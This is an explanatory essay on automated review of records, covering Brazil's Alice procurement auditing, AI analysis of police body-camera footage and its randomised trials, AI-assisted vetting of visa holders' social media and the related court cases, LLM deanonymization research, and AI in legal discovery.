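Brazil's comptroller's office now also uses a program called Alice, which checks public purchases for signs of fraud and error. These purchases equal about 10% of the country's GDP, according to the OECD's *Robot Alice bid contract and notice analyser*. Alice collects new documents every day, assesses their risks and sends alerts to auditors. Rocha, Rezende and Oliveira (2022) report that the comptroller's office alone had suspended more than R$9.7 billion in purchases in response to its alerts. In one evaluation, however, the office's auditors judged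 76.4% of the alerts to be unfounded, and checking them took up a lot of the auditors' time.

A newer version uses language models to read tender documents and looks for inflated prices, links between bidders and wording that shuts out competitors. The Brazilian Federal Court of Accounts' *ALICE 360 V2* (2025) describes a pilot with eight organisations that analysed 1.5 million items a month and made auditors four times as productive. The Netherlands Court of Audit used AI for a different purpose, to find energy-saving subsidies that paid for things the law already required (Ligthart, Lampers and colleagues, *Using AI and Data Analysis in a Performance Audit to Determine Overlap*, 2026).

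Choosing targets by risk could deter more misconduct than a lottery with the same number of auditors. Suppose a fifth of municipalities are corrupt and auditors can visit 5% of all municipalities. A lottery gives a corrupt mayor a 5% chance of a visit. If auditors instead used a risk model and visited 21% of the corrupt municipalities and 1% of the honest ones, they would make the same number of visits, but a corrupt mayor's risk would be about four times as high. But officials may learn what raises an alert and avoid it, as officials in Chile avoided auctions. Choosing some targets at random would make this harder.

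The Brazilian figures, like the number of positive re-tests in sport, don't measure deterrence. Alice also flags purchases while they are still under way, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a review that comes years later. Researchers could measure deterrence by comparing how the prices public bodies pay change when they come under the new system with how prices change elsewhere. They would also need to inspect some of the goods, because officials who know that a model reads the tender documents might simply write better documents.

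Software can also analyse old audits. *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (2025) uses the text of Brazil's audit reports from 2003 to 2011 to calculate a corruption index for every municipality audited in that period. The index agrees reasonably well with counts researchers had made by hand for some of those municipalities. Hand counting was too slow to cover them all, so some mayors who left office long ago now have a corruption score for the first time.

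## Police camera footage that software can now review

Over the past decade, American police departments have recorded an enormous amount of video that almost nobody watches. They gave officers body-worn cameras after several police killings, including that of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014, hoping that officers would behave better on camera. According to ProPublica, a news organisation, most of the footage simply goes into storage. Axon, the largest American supplier of the cameras, holds video that would take more than 5,000 years to watch.

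In the deterrence formula, a police camera raises the chance that a record of misconduct survives, but does little to raise the chance that anyone reviews it. Software has recently started to make review more likely, and researchers have run randomised trials of both the cameras and the software.

Watching all the footage without software would take many people. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) reports that 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours in a year-long London trial. The police then planned to buy around 20,000 cameras. If each recorded as much as the cameras in the trial, about 170 people would have to watch full time to keep up.

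### Trials of cameras alone

*The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2014) describes the first randomised trial of police body-worn cameras, in Rialto, a Californian city of 100,000 people. For a year from February 2012, officers wore cameras on randomly chosen patrol shifts. They used force 17 times on shifts without cameras and 8 times on shifts with them, a borderline statistically significant difference.

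Complaints fell from 24 in the year before the trial to three during it. This only compares the trial with the year before, and two of the three complaints came from shifts with cameras. Force also fell on shifts both with and without cameras, from 67 incidents the year before to 25 in total. Ariel and colleagues think officers got used to behaving well and continued to do so when they weren't wearing a camera. That is plausible, since the same 54 officers worked both kinds of shift, but any other change in Rialto that year could also explain the fall. Farrar worked for the Rialto police, and the researchers worked with the camera company Taser to equip the officers.

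*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) reports a much larger trial in Washington, DC. The researchers randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without, and followed both groups for at least seven months. The cameras had no detectable effect on use of force, complaints, arrests or court outcomes. The best estimate was 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers a year with cameras, but the data were consistent with anything from about 97 fewer to 245 more.

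| | Rialto | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of random assignment | 988 shifts | 2,224 officers |
| Force | 8 incidents with cameras, 17 without | 74 more per 1,000 officers a year with cameras (not significant) |
| Complaints | 2 with cameras, 1 without | 57 more per 1,000 officers a year with cameras (not significant) |
| Before and after | Force fell from 67 to 25, complaints from 24 to 3 | No change in either group |

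Results from other trials also conflict. In London, teams wearing cameras received 33% fewer allegations per officer. *Body-worn Cameras*, from the US Justice Department's evidence guide CrimeSolutions, rates an Australian programme as having "Negative Effects" on both force and complaints. A systematic review that Mustafa and Husain cite found no clear or consistent effects on most kinds of behaviour.

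### Why cameras may have changed so little

Officers' choices about when to leave their cameras off don't easily explain why Washington and Rialto got such different results, because both departments had strict rules about recording. Officers in Washington had to start recording as soon as they received a call, and those in Rialto had to record nearly every encounter with the public. On 98% of days in 2016, the Washington police uploaded at least as many videos as the camera-wearing officers had calls, though some recordings could still have started late. Discretion over recording may matter more in departments with looser rules.

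Yokum and colleagues also considered whether officers without cameras had behaved better because a colleague was wearing one, since about a third of calls involved officers from both groups. That should have made force and complaints fall across the city when the cameras arrived, but they didn't. Bystanders' phones and street cameras may also have already changed how officers behaved. The researchers checked what happened at night, when fewer of those cameras would be filming, and again found no effect from the body cameras.

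Officers may also know that nobody will watch the footage. *AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers*, a report on a trial in Arizona, argues that cameras can improve officers' behaviour only if the officers believe that someone will review the recordings. The Rialto and Washington trials did not test this, because neither varied how much of the footage anyone watched. In Rialto, though, the researchers sampled recordings to check that officers wore their cameras, and officers routinely watched their own encounters. The 54 officers in Rialto's small department may also have felt more closely watched than the thousand in Washington's larger one.

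Automated review should do more to change how officers talk than how often they use force. Suppose supervisors see 1% of ordinary footage but half of the footage in which an officer punches someone, because the person punched often complains. If software checked all the footage, the department would be 100 times as likely to see an insult but only twice as likely to see a punch.

### Software that checks every recording

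Truleo, a Chicago company, makes software that analyses the audio from body cameras. Supervisors choose what it should flag, such as swearing, interrupting people, using force or muting the camera. The software also rates how professional the officer was. In WBHM's *Human reviewers can’t keep up with police bodycam videos*, the police chief of Alameda, California, looks up a traffic stop and finds that the officer was rated well, partly for quickly explaining the reason for the stop. A competing product, TrustStat, also analyses movements and facial expressions, and picks out videos for a supervisor to watch.

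Researchers at the University of South Carolina and Clemson University studied the review software Truleo in Aurora, Colorado, where the city paid $250,000 to use it for a year. The Denver Post reported that incidents of profanity, insults, threats and inappropriate language fell by 57% among 220 officers over six months in 2023. Stirm Group's press release *Study* mentions another 180 deputies in Richland County, South Carolina.

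*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports two randomised trials, probably the same ones. One agency was under a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement to reform, as Aurora was. Its officers had significantly fewer interactions of substandard professionalism. In the other agency, which had no outside oversight, officers had more highly professional interactions. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, which limited their freedom to pick the best-looking results. Still, the two trials found effects on different outcomes, so neither finding confirms the other.

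The Arizona trial was less encouraging. Michael White and Aili Malm of Arizona State University led it, with a grant from the foundation Arnold Ventures. They randomly assigned officers in two departments, Apache Junction and Casa Grande, to work with or without Truleo for six months. Officers with Truleo received its "High Professionalism" rating more often, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. When the researchers pooled the departments, the fall was significant in only some versions of the analysis, and those results were sensitive to corrections for testing many outcomes. Without such corrections, testing six independent measures in each of two departments would give about a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one looking significant by luck.

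No trial so far is fully independent of the vendor. University researchers ran the trials, and a foundation funded the one in Arizona, but Truleo's software produced the professionalism ratings there and apparently in Aurora too. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work* (Heydari, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025), a civil-liberties evaluation of Truleo, calls for independent tests of its claimed benefits. The Arizona figures on force are more useful for testing those benefits because they don't depend on Truleo's definition of professionalism.

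The Arizona study compared officers' ratings, so the software must have rated the control group too. The groups presumably differed in whether officers and their supervisors saw and used the results. Truleo's co-founder, Anthony Tassone, says the product works best where officers know about it and can follow their own assessments. Some of any improvement may therefore come from coaching. An officer who learns from a transcript that he keeps interrupting people may stop even if he doesn't fear punishment.

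Officers may also learn to say what earns a high rating from the software, a worry NPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) raises. Henne, Gretton and Samuels-Wortley doubt that "professionalism", as Truleo defines it, has much to do with an officer's core duties. An officer could explain an unlawful search politely and be rated well for it.

### How often the software is wrong

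Mustafa and Husain tested several AI systems on 27 published British police recordings. The best system processed a minute of footage in less than a minute, but 13.6% of the events it reported had no support in the recording. It also attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker, an error that could put a driver's insult in an officer's name. The recordings came mostly from news outlets and over-represented serious incidents, so error rates on routine footage may differ.

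Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* describes another test, in which 12 models had to identify what was happening in one-minute clips, such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone. The best model was right on about 77% of the clips. The models were general-purpose ones such as GPT-4.1 and are now well out of date. Neither test included Truleo, whose task is easier in some ways because it analyses only sound.

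Even a low error rate can produce many false positives, because most recordings contain nothing wrong. Suppose 50 out of 10,000 recordings contain an insult, and the software finds them all but also wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would flag 249 recordings, and 199 of those would be false positives. A supervisor could rule these out by watching the 249 flagged recordings, which is far less work than watching all 10,000. But a busy supervisor might trust the flags without watching the recordings.

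### Objections from police unions

Seattle's police stopped using Truleo in early 2023. The police union had called it a form of "spying" on officers, and Axios' *Seattle police union accuses department of "spying" on officers* (2023) suggests that the union's objections may have been the main reason. The department's head of analytics instead said it had ended a trial because of reactions to news coverage, according to Axios' *Seattle police stop using AI system to analyze bodycam footage* (2023). But the department had renewed a two-year, $400,000 contract, as Carter reports in *Decision to halt program analyzing Seattle police bodycam video under scrutiny*, so the program seems to have been more than a trial.

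The union's Mike Solan later told NPR that he didn't oppose Truleo itself, but thought the union should negotiate how the department used it. Tassone answers such objections by saying that officers enjoy the feedback and study their footage like athletes after a game. The ACLU of Washington was concerned that the cameras also record a great deal about members of the public, including people who aren't suspected of a crime.

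Advocates of police accountability criticised the cancellation, which came weeks after a recording accidentally captured a union official laughing about the death of a young woman whom another officer had killed. The city council later set aside $250,000 for Truleo, but by September 2024 the department hadn't resumed using it. Vallejo, California, also cancelled its contract after a union backlash. Aurora let its contract lapse in March 2024, months before the trial's results became public.

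### Discipline based on footage nobody complained about

Philadelphia police policy forbids disciplining officers for anything a supervisor finds in a spot check of their videos. Hans Menos, former head of the city's civilian oversight body, says the police union pushed for this rule. A reasonable argument for it is that a supervisor with a grudge could search an officer's videos for something regrettable. Officers with cameras in Washington each recorded about 120 hours a year, and most people would say something regrettable in that time. Software would make the search much easier. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank, unions are wary of a "digital supervisor" that micromanages officers.

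Menos replies that cities bought the cameras because the public wanted more oversight, and that limiting how supervisors can use them is worse than not requiring supervisors to use them at all. In the deterrence formula, Philadelphia's rule reduces the chance of punishment for anything found in a spot check to zero, however much footage the software reviews. An officer would then worry only about incidents that came to light some other way. A narrower rule could exempt minor lapses and still allow discipline for serious misconduct, which would deal with most of the problem of vindictive supervisors.

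The public usually can't tell what a department does with the results. Tassone says that most departments using Truleo won't publish its findings, because of pressure from unions and management. Heydari and colleagues argue that footage should count as "civic data" that belongs to the public, so that outsiders can study it. Outside access would make the software's findings harder for a department to ignore, but it would also let more people see recordings of civilians in distress.

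### How long the footage lasts

Most departments discard recordings after 90 days unless an investigation needs them, according to Princeton Engineering, so most of this footage will never be reviewed years later. An officer who insults a driver today therefore has little reason to fear that a better model will review the recording in ten years. Fan, a legal scholar who studied the camera policies of America's largest cities, says departments keep footage for prosecutions but often overlook its value for oversight. Departments that use Truleo upload new recordings every day, so the trials provide evidence about the effects of prompt review.

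Where the recordings survive, software can uncover misconduct that other records don't show. In 2013 a federal court found that New York's police were stopping people unconstitutionally and appointed a monitor to oversee reforms. Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2026), in *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?*, used language models and other machine-learning tools to analyse the department's camera footage. Across thousands of recordings, they found racial disparities in how officers treated people and evidence of stops that officers hadn't reported, according to the University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities*.

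## AI review of visa holders' social media posts

Unlike police officers, who can look up the rules a supervisor will apply to their footage, foreign students who posted about the war in Gaza in late 2023 couldn't look up how their posts would be judged, because the administration that would judge them took office more than a year later. Under US immigration policy at the time, officials were supposed to disregard lawful speech. In 2025 the new administration began searching old posts, partly with AI, for views it objected to, and revoked the visas of some of the people who wrote them.

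Most of the public record comes from two lawsuits. In *AAUP v. Rubio*, associations of professors challenged the arrests of pro-Palestinian protesters, and officials had to testify. In *UAW v. State Department*, three unions with many members at universities are challenging the social media searches. UAW, CWA and AFT's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) compiles official statements, press reports and members' accounts, but a complaint presents one side's allegations.

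### What officials have confirmed

In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio ordered consulates to check the social media of certain applicants for student and exchange visas. These applicants included anyone who had held such a visa in the United States between 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel, and 31 August 2024. Those dates cover the main campus protests, and the order applied to these people whether or not they had posted anything. By the end of 2025 the State Department had extended the checks to all student and exchange applicants and to skilled workers on H-1B visas. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides on green cards and work permits, reported 12,502 social media checks in the 2025 fiscal year and said it counts support for anti-American views against applicants.

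Officials also testified about a team at the Department of Homeland Security that searched protesters' posts and other public information. Its leaders gave it thousands of names. The department produced between 100 and 200 reports on the student protests, according to the trial judge's *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* (Young, 2025). In one report, the department concluded that Badar Khan Suri, a researcher at Georgetown University, "appears to post pro-Palestinian content". The State Department revoked his visa, and immigration agents arrested him outside his home.

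The role of AI is less clear. In March 2025 Axios, citing senior State Department officials, reported that an initiative called "Catch and Revoke" included AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts. Rubio refused to explain how officials were finding people, saying they were "looking for more", before later using the initiative's name in public. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations, justified buying one company's search tools by arguing that staff couldn't do the same analysis by hand. The Intercept (2025) notes that the government has repeatedly said it uses AI to vet visa holders, but the exact tools remain unknown.

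No public evidence shows that AI picked out any of the best-known targets. The trial revealed that officials had used tips from two pro-Israel groups, Canary Mission and Betar U.S., to compile reports on protesters, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Student Deportation Policy Ruled Unconstitutional*. Those protesters may have been at greater risk from activists' tips than from software. For everyone else, the chilling effect depends on what they believe the software can do. One graduate student in the unions' case learned about the AI monitoring from the news, then removed old "likes" from Instagram and deleted posts from a private Twitter account that didn't carry the student's real name.

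### How lawful posts came to carry a penalty

The administration acted against these posts, which Congress hadn't banned, by making new use of two powers in the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952, as amended. The first lets the government deport someone whose presence the Secretary of State reasonably believes could have serious foreign policy consequences. Lawful statements generally aren't grounds for deportation under this power unless the Secretary personally determines that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake. Before 2025 the government had used this power only a handful of times, and Young found no evidence that anyone had ever applied it to speech inside the country. The second power lets the State Department revoke a visa at any time, at its discretion, and has no exception for lawful speech.

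Policy had limited officials' use of these powers. In 2021 the Secretary of Homeland Security wrote that a non-citizen's exercise of free speech rights should never be a factor in enforcement. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order to ensure that foreigners in the country "do not bear hostile attitudes" towards its culture, government or founding principles. Another order that month directed agencies to use all available legal tools against antisemitic harassment and violence.

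In March 2024, Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University, and three others wrote an article for the student newspaper criticising the university's response to the war. A year later, immigration agents detained her. A government spokesperson said investigators had found she supported Hamas. An immigration judge later ruled that the government hadn't shown grounds to deport her.

Visa holders have much less protection against later rule changes than athletes do. Anti-doping authorities test an athlete's old sample only for substances that were banned when they collected it. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment, but the Supreme Court has long treated deportation as a civil matter, so the rule doesn't apply. Hindsight bias may also lead a later reader to judge a post unfairly, for instance by reading an early message of support for a protest in light of what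 some protesters did afterwards.

The list of unwelcome views has also grown. The day after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, the Deputy Secretary of State warned foreigners against making light of it. A month later the State Department announced that it had revoked six people's visas, and it published examples of what they had written. In 2026 The New York Times reported on training materials that told officers to treat a history of supporting anti-American views as "overwhelmingly negative" in green card decisions. One of the materials' examples of a damaging post was a map with Israel's name crossed out and replaced with "Palestine".

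### What the court found in AAUP v. Rubio

After a nine-day trial with 15 witnesses, Young ruled in September 2025 that non-citizens lawfully in the country have the same free speech rights as citizens. He also found by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually require, that Rubio and the Homeland Security Secretary, Kristi Noem, had set out to chill the speech of non-citizens in the associations. In his view, the deportation cases were still having that effect when he ruled, WBUR (2025) reported.

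Nadje Al-Ali, a Brown University professor with a green card, testified that she had cancelled research travel to the Middle East and stayed away from protests. She had also dropped a planned article criticising Hamas from a feminist point of view. No official had threatened anyone for criticising Hamas, but she thought writing about the subject at all had become too risky.

Young found that officials had acted against a few people partly to silence others like them, but he didn't find a policy of deporting everyone with pro-Palestinian views. Even a small risk can prevent a post because a post, like the engineer's safety warning, brings its author so little. A handful of harsh cases would usually be a poor deterrent to crime. If 200 of the roughly 1.5 million foreign students in the country lost their visas over something they had posted, the risk would be 1 in 7,500. A student who would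 pay $300,000 to stay would then face an expected loss of $40 for posting, which is more than most posts are worth to their authors. Students who had led protests faced a much higher risk.

### What union members said they changed

The three unions surveyed their members about the monitoring. The UAW represents car workers and about 120,000 people in higher education. The AFT represents teachers and university staff, and the CWA represents mainly communications workers. The table includes only respondents who had already heard of the monitoring, and its last column covers everyone who didn't report being a non-citizen.

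| Union | Respondents | Changed their social media use | Non-citizens who did | Others who did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAW | 770 | 61% | 217 of 257 (84%) | 254 of 513 (50%) |
| AFT | 1,008 | 33% | 43 of 54 (80%) | 289 of 954 (30%) |
| CWA | 126 | 33% | 4 of 9 (44%) | 37 of 117 (32%) |

Half of the UAW respondents had held back from posting at least once. Some had removed posts (178) or deleted whole accounts (122), and many reported more than one change. More respondents had cut back on criticism of the Trump administration (416) than on criticism of Israel or support for Palestinians (394). Citizens often said they were protecting someone else, such as a foreign classmate or a spouse. A few people reacted the other way, and some members, especially citizens, became more active in their union because of the monitoring.

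Individual members described what they had given up. One CWA member with a green card deleted an X account because there were too many old posts to check. This hurt their job prospects, because people in their field are expected to build an online portfolio. The same member also removed Palestinian topics from a course they taught, in case a lecture ended up online. A UAW member stopped promoting fundraisers for the Red Cross and Doctors Without Borders. Others have stayed in the United States because they fear failing the check when they apply for a new visa to return.

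Twenty-seven UAW respondents had made a private account public, mostly because they feared that keeping it private would count against them. The unions allege that the government requires people renewing a visa to make their profiles public, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases. Almost all of the 27 had also taken steps to limit what others could see.

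These figures have weaknesses. The unions collected them for a lawsuit, only a small fraction of members answered, and people with strong feelings were probably more likely to respond. Leaving out respondents who hadn't heard of the monitoring also raises the percentages. Counting them as unaffected would lower the AFT's overall figure from 33% to 20%. The gap between non-citizens and other members is more convincing, since both groups answered the same questions. It could still be biased in either direction, because frightened non-citizens had more reason to take part, but the most frightened may have avoided a survey about surveillance.

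### The government's defence

The government's lawyers have mostly argued that the unions have no right to bring the case. In *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, Clayton and Jude (2026) object that the complaint relies on pooled survey results and short descriptions of anonymous members, none of whom faces an imminent and credible threat. They cite *Laird v. Tatum*, a 1972 case about Army surveillance of civilians, in which the Supreme Court held that people couldn't sue merely because knowing about a surveillance programme made them afraid to speak. They also argue that Congress sent disputes over deportation to the immigration courts and barred district judges from deciding them.

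It is reasonable to object to relying on anonymous members' statements as evidence, because nobody can check them. But people who fear officials' attention are also unlikely to sign a public statement, so a strict rule against anonymity would make the most severe chilling effects the hardest to bring to court.

On the searches, Clayton and Jude say that the unions misread Rubio's order to the consulates. They say a post can only prompt further questions about an applicant, and a consular officer can revoke a visa only with specific information that the person is ineligible under the law, not on mere suspicion. But the State Department's manual allows the department itself to revoke a visa when it only suspects ineligibility, so the limit on consular officers doesn't protect visa holders from officials in Washington.

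Rubio relies on the 1952 Act's foreign policy provision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge finds Trump officials unlawfully targeted noncitizens for deportation over Gaza protests*. Officials also describe a visa as a privilege and warn about missing a real threat. John Armstrong, the State Department's senior consular official, testified that mistakes in vetting could lead to another 9/11. That danger is a good reason to search for people planning violence, but a weaker reason to search for opinions about American culture unless such opinions help predict violence. The government's filing doesn't try to show that they do.

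By late 2026 the administration had lost several times in court, but no appeals court had settled the main questions. Young declined to issue a broad injunction, as Bloomberg Government's *Noem, Rubio Slammed for ‘Breathtaking’ Free Speech Plot* (2026) reported. In January 2026 he instead declared the deportation policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He also gave members of the associations a quick way to challenge changes to their immigration status, but the appeals court has suspended that remedy, according to Knight Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*. Both sides have finished their written arguments in the appeal and are waiting for a hearing date.

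In a separate case, *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026), a student newspaper and other plaintiffs challenged the government's powers to deport people and revoke visas. Judge Noël Wise ruled in August 2026 that deporting foreign students over their speech is unconstitutional (Spitalniak, 2026). On 1 October a third judge, Alvin Hellerstein, refused to dismiss the unions' case, according to EFF (2026), the digital-rights group that represents them. His decision lets the case continue but doesn't establish that the surveillance works as the unions describe or that it is illegal.

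### Chilling effects in search and reading data

Court cases rarely show how much less people said. Researchers had a better chance to measure a change in behaviour after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the US National Security Agency's mass collection of internet data. The news broke suddenly, and websites were already counting what people looked up, so researchers could compare the counts from before and after.

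*Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (Penney, 2016) tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. Penney chose the articles using a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. After Edward Snowden revealed NSA surveillance in June 2013, views fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the comparison, and a rising trend became a falling one that lasted until the data ended. Views of less sensitive articles about security agencies fell much less.

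The main criticism is that other things also changed in 2013. People look up terrorism when it is in the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing that April may have raised the numbers just before the revelations. Readers were also moving from computers to phones. The comparison articles partly address this problem, but a trend in 48 articles is sensitive to which articles a researcher picks.

Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google search data for 282 terms in 11 countries. They asked people to rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government, then compared searches for risky and harmless terms before and after the revelations. Searches for the risky terms fell, by about 2% in an early version of the study. The study mainly covers the months just after the revelations, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasted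 for years. Google's public data also give only relative popularity, and people who switched to a more private search engine would look the same as people who stopped searching. In the terms used for the purchasing manager, switching would be an off-record shift, not a chilling effect.

Preibusch (2015), in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, found that attention to privacy rose only briefly and that people hardly changed their behaviour, despite continuing media coverage. This is some evidence against a large and lasting effect. But the study mainly concerns whether people sought information about privacy or adopted tools to protect it, and someone can stop reading about al-Qaeda without doing either.

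Experiments avoid confounding by other events but are more artificial. Stoycheff (2016), in *Under Surveillance*, reminded some participants of government monitoring and then asked if they would comment on an imaginary Facebook post about American air strikes. The reminder made people less willing to speak when they thought others disagreed with them. The study consisted of a single session, so it did not measure how long the effect lasts.

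A 2% fall in searches is compatible with 84% of the UAW's non-citizens changing their behaviour, because the search figure measures total volume while the survey counts anyone who made any change. If 80% of people each held back one post in 40, total posting would fall by only 2%. The visa holders also faced a specific threat of losing their right to stay, whereas hardly any Wikipedia readers expected a penalty. The effect on visa holders is therefore probably larger than in 2013, though nobody has measured it in the same way. Researchers could measure it by comparing how often foreign and American graduate students posted about politics before and after March 2025, provided they had saved the posts before any were deleted.

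### Why uncertain standards silence more than they forbid

Someone who knows exactly what a reader will punish can safely say anything else. If posts are scored from 0 to 100 for how critical they are, and officials punish anything above 70, a careful author will still write posts that score up to 70.

Now suppose the author doesn't know where the line is and thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 100. The average is still 70, but a post at level x now has a (x − 40) / 60 chance of punishment. If the penalty is 100 times as bad as the post is worth, the author will accept a risk of at most 1%, so will write nothing above 40.6. The author therefore withholds posts between 40.6 and 70, although officials may have had no objection to them. The table gives the most critical post the author would write under different assumptions.

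| What the author believes about the line | Penalty 100 times the post's value | Penalty 1.25 times the post's value |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Anywhere from 40 to 100 | 40.6 | 88 |
| Anywhere from 20 to 120 | 21 | 100 |

(A line above 100 means that officials would punish nothing.) When the penalty is small, uncertainty makes the author bolder, because the line may turn out to be higher than expected. Visa holders face a large penalty, so uncertainty makes them more cautious. Losing a visa can end a degree, a job and a life in the country, and a post is worth very little by comparison.

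The possibility of later review widens the range of posts that seem risky. Visa holders can make a fair guess at what officials object to now, but a post may still exist in ten years, when a future government might object to the opposite opinions. A student who deletes criticism of Israel today could find that a later administration holds praise of Israel against people. If visa holders take both possibilities seriously, only bland posts will seem safe to them.

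The unions argue that the list of unwelcome views already changes unpredictably, and that this discourages speech even more. One member made an Instagram account private because "even something small could get you in trouble". Visa applicants also have to account for about five years of posts, most of which they wrote before they knew what officials would look for.

In a later book, *Chilling Effects* (2025), Penney argues that people who don't know what is safe copy what others do, so surveillance produces conformity as well as silence. Newer members of the Federal Reserve's committee seem to have become more conformist too, though they knew roughly who would read their transcripts. If Penney is right, a chilling effect can reinforce itself, because each person who stops posting makes the subject look more dangerous to everyone else. In the CWA survey, 48 of the 223 people said that accounts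 they relied on for information had cut back on posts about politics or labour.

To limit the damage, a government could publish a narrow list of what counts against an applicant and promise to apply it only to later posts. People would then know which posts could count against them. They would still have to trust the next government to keep the promise, and the 2021 policy lasted less than four years.

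### What happens to pseudonyms

Many people have used pseudonyms to say things they wouldn't say under their own names. Across the three surveys, 140 respondents said they had changed an account to separate it from their identity. Recent research suggests that pseudonyms give much less protection than they used to.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could identify the person behind a pseudonymous account. In one test the models matched Hacker News users to their real identities, and in others they matched pairs of Reddit accounts. In the best result, the system correctly identified 68% of users (recall), and 90% of the answers it gave were right (precision). For 1,000 pseudonymous users, those rates would mean 680 correct matches and about 76 wrong ones. The best older method, which used no language model,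 found almost nobody at the same precision. A skilled investigator could have done similar work before, but it would have taken hours for each person.

The success rate against careful people is probably lower. To check the matches, researchers need users whose identities they already know, and someone who has linked a Hacker News account to their real name wasn't trying very hard to hide. A search is also harder when the right person may not be among the candidates. But models have improved since the study, and an investigator can run a newer one on the same posts.

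One test split a single Reddit user's history into an earlier and a later part and treated them as two accounts. The models could often match the two. People who abandon a pseudonym and start a new one may therefore still be linked to their old account. Deleting the old account helps only if nobody copied it first, and copies of large forums are easy to find.

Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users. Their results don't show that any government identifies visa holders this way. US officials have an easier method, since applicants have to list their accounts. If an applicant leaves out a pseudonymous account and someone later connects it to them, the omission itself could count against them.

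Wrong matches are also a danger. In the example above, 76 people would have someone else's opinions attached to their names. People can't easily prove they didn't write a post, and an official with thousands of files may not check. So even someone who has never posted anything controversial has some reason to worry about what a model will find.

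## Companies whose staff avoid leaving written records

A company decides which of its employees' messages to store and for how long. In the United States, the future reader it fears most is often an opposing lawyer, who can demand internal emails and chats years after staff wrote them. Some companies have set their chats to delete automatically, and some employees have moved business to private apps. Other companies now record more than they used to, because AI tools work better with complete records.

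### How lawyers search millions of messages

Discovery is the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents, including emails, chats and private notes. Most companies are free to delete old messages until they have reason to expect a lawsuit. From then on they must preserve anything that might be relevant, and they usually send staff a notice, called a litigation hold, telling them to do so. Destroying evidence after that point is called spoliation, and a judge can punish it.

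The cost of reading used to limit what discovery could reveal. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and reads 50 messages an hour, reviewing a million messages would cost $1.2 million. Karpathy's grading run cost six cents per forum thread. Most emails are much shorter than a thread, so a model could probably read the same million for well under $60,000.

Lawyers were using software to review documents before language models existed. In technology-assisted review, they label a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a program learns from the labels how to sort the rest. In 2011 Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared this method with human reviewers on emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. Teams using software found about 77% of the relevant documents, and about 85% of the documents they picked were relevant. Human reviewers found about 59% of the relevant documents, and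 about 32% of the documents they picked were relevant. Grossman and Cormack had chosen two of the most successful software teams, so typical software results at the time were probably worse. But those programs were much cruder than current models, which can follow written instructions about what to look for.

Lawyers can estimate what share of the relevant messages a model found in a particular case by checking a sample of what it discarded. Suppose a model picks 20,000 messages out of a million, and 17,000 of them are relevant. The lawyers then read 1,500 of the 980,000 discarded messages and find six relevant ones, or 0.4%. That implies the model missed about 3,920 relevant messages, so it found 17,000 out of about 20,920, or 81%. A company that used a model to look for misconduct in its own archive could run the same check.

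Courts now order companies to hand over more records than any team of people could read. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reported that in March 2026 a magistrate judge in the copyright litigation against OpenAI ordered the company to produce two collections of chat logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, after removing details that identify users. Even if AI makes such records cheap to read, opposing lawyers can't search a purchasing manager's emails until somebody sues the company.

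### Google's self-deleting chats

Google is often sued. At any given time, thousands of its employees are under a litigation hold, according to eDiscovery Today's *Google Sanctioned for Google Chat Spoliation* (2023). Google also trained staff to "communicate with care". Federal judge James Donato found that employees took the training seriously, and that some had worried in writing about the risks of preserving chats.

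Google's internal chat system deleted messages after 24 hours by default. An employee could turn history on, but this saved only later messages. The US Department of Justice (2023), which was suing Google over its search engine, argued in a court motion that the company should have suspended the deletion in mid-2019, when it reasonably expected the lawsuit. Google instead left each employee to decide which chats to save, and few changed the setting. In the department's view, Google destroyed a whole category of written communication every day for nearly four years.

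Donato was handling a different set of lawsuits, in which the games company Epic, 38 states and others challenged the rules of Google's app store. He did not object to the 24-hour default, writing that Google was free to choose any retention period. But Google "fell strikingly short" of its duties once the lawsuits had begun, he wrote, Courthouse News reported. It had assured the court that it was taking appropriate steps to preserve evidence, without mentioning chats, Legal Dive noted. It had also never checked whether employees were saving their chats. Donato concluded that Google "intended to subvert the discovery process", according to Winston & Strawn's *Ephemeral Messaging and Permanent Consequences*.

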